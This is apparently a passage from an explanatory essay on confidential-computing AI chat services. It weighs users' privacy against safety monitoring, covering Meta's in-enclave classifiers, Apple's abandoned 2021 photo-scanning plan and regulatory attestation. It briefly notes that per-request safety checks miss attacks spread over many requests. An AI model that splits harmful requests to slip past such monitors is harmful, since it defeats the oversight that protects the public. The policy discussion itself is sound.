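All these tools verify totals, or rules fixed in advance, and leave the provider no text that anyone could search later. If the Tumbler Ridge shooter had used such a service, OpenAI's staff could not have read her messages before or after the attack. People who want safety monitoring consider this a serious defect, while privacy advocates consider it the purpose. If a court ordered the provider to preserve every conversation, as one ordered OpenAI to do in 2025, the provider would have nothing to preserve. To comply in future, it would have to change its program, and the change would appear in the public log. The user's phone may still hold a copy of the conversation, which police could seek with a warrant.

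The usual attempt at a compromise is to run the safety check inside the enclave or on the user's device. In Meta's system, classifiers can examine a request inside the enclave, and Meta can't see their results or even infer them from the amount of traffic. A chatbot could refuse to help plan an attack, or give someone in crisis a helpline number, and nobody else would know. This would also help with the Canadian bill's crisis rule, which seems to encourage companies to keep conversations as proof of compliance. A regulator could instead confirm from the attestation that every conversation passed through the crisis check, test the check on invented conversations, and collect a monthly count of how often it intervened.

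A silent refusal would not have sent police to Van Rootselaar's home, so some people would want the check to raise an alarm. Apple announced a similar check for photographs in 2021. iPhones would compare pictures with known images of child abuse before uploading them, and Apple would be able to open the matching ones only after about 30 matches. Fourteen security experts, including Matt Blaze and Steven Bellovin, argued that year that any system that scans people's devices for one kind of content can later scan for others. Apple abandoned the plan in 2022.

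The objection is stronger for conversations. A list of known images has fixed contents, but a classifier has to infer what people mean, so its alarms would often be about harmless people. A human reviewer could correct these mistakes only by reading the text, which would then have to leave the enclave. The check also covers only what the phone sends, so it would miss attacks spread over many requests, which are the reason Anthropic brought back 30-day storage.

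Attestation prevents a company from adding a new check in secret, which addresses part of the objection. But Meta keeps its models and their instructions private and publishes only their fingerprints. Outsiders could see that the classifier had changed without learning whether it now looked for bomb-making or for plans to hold a protest. A law that required such checks could also require companies to give each new classifier to an independent tester before phones would accept it. The tester would have to be able to refuse a government that wanted the classifier to look for protest plans.
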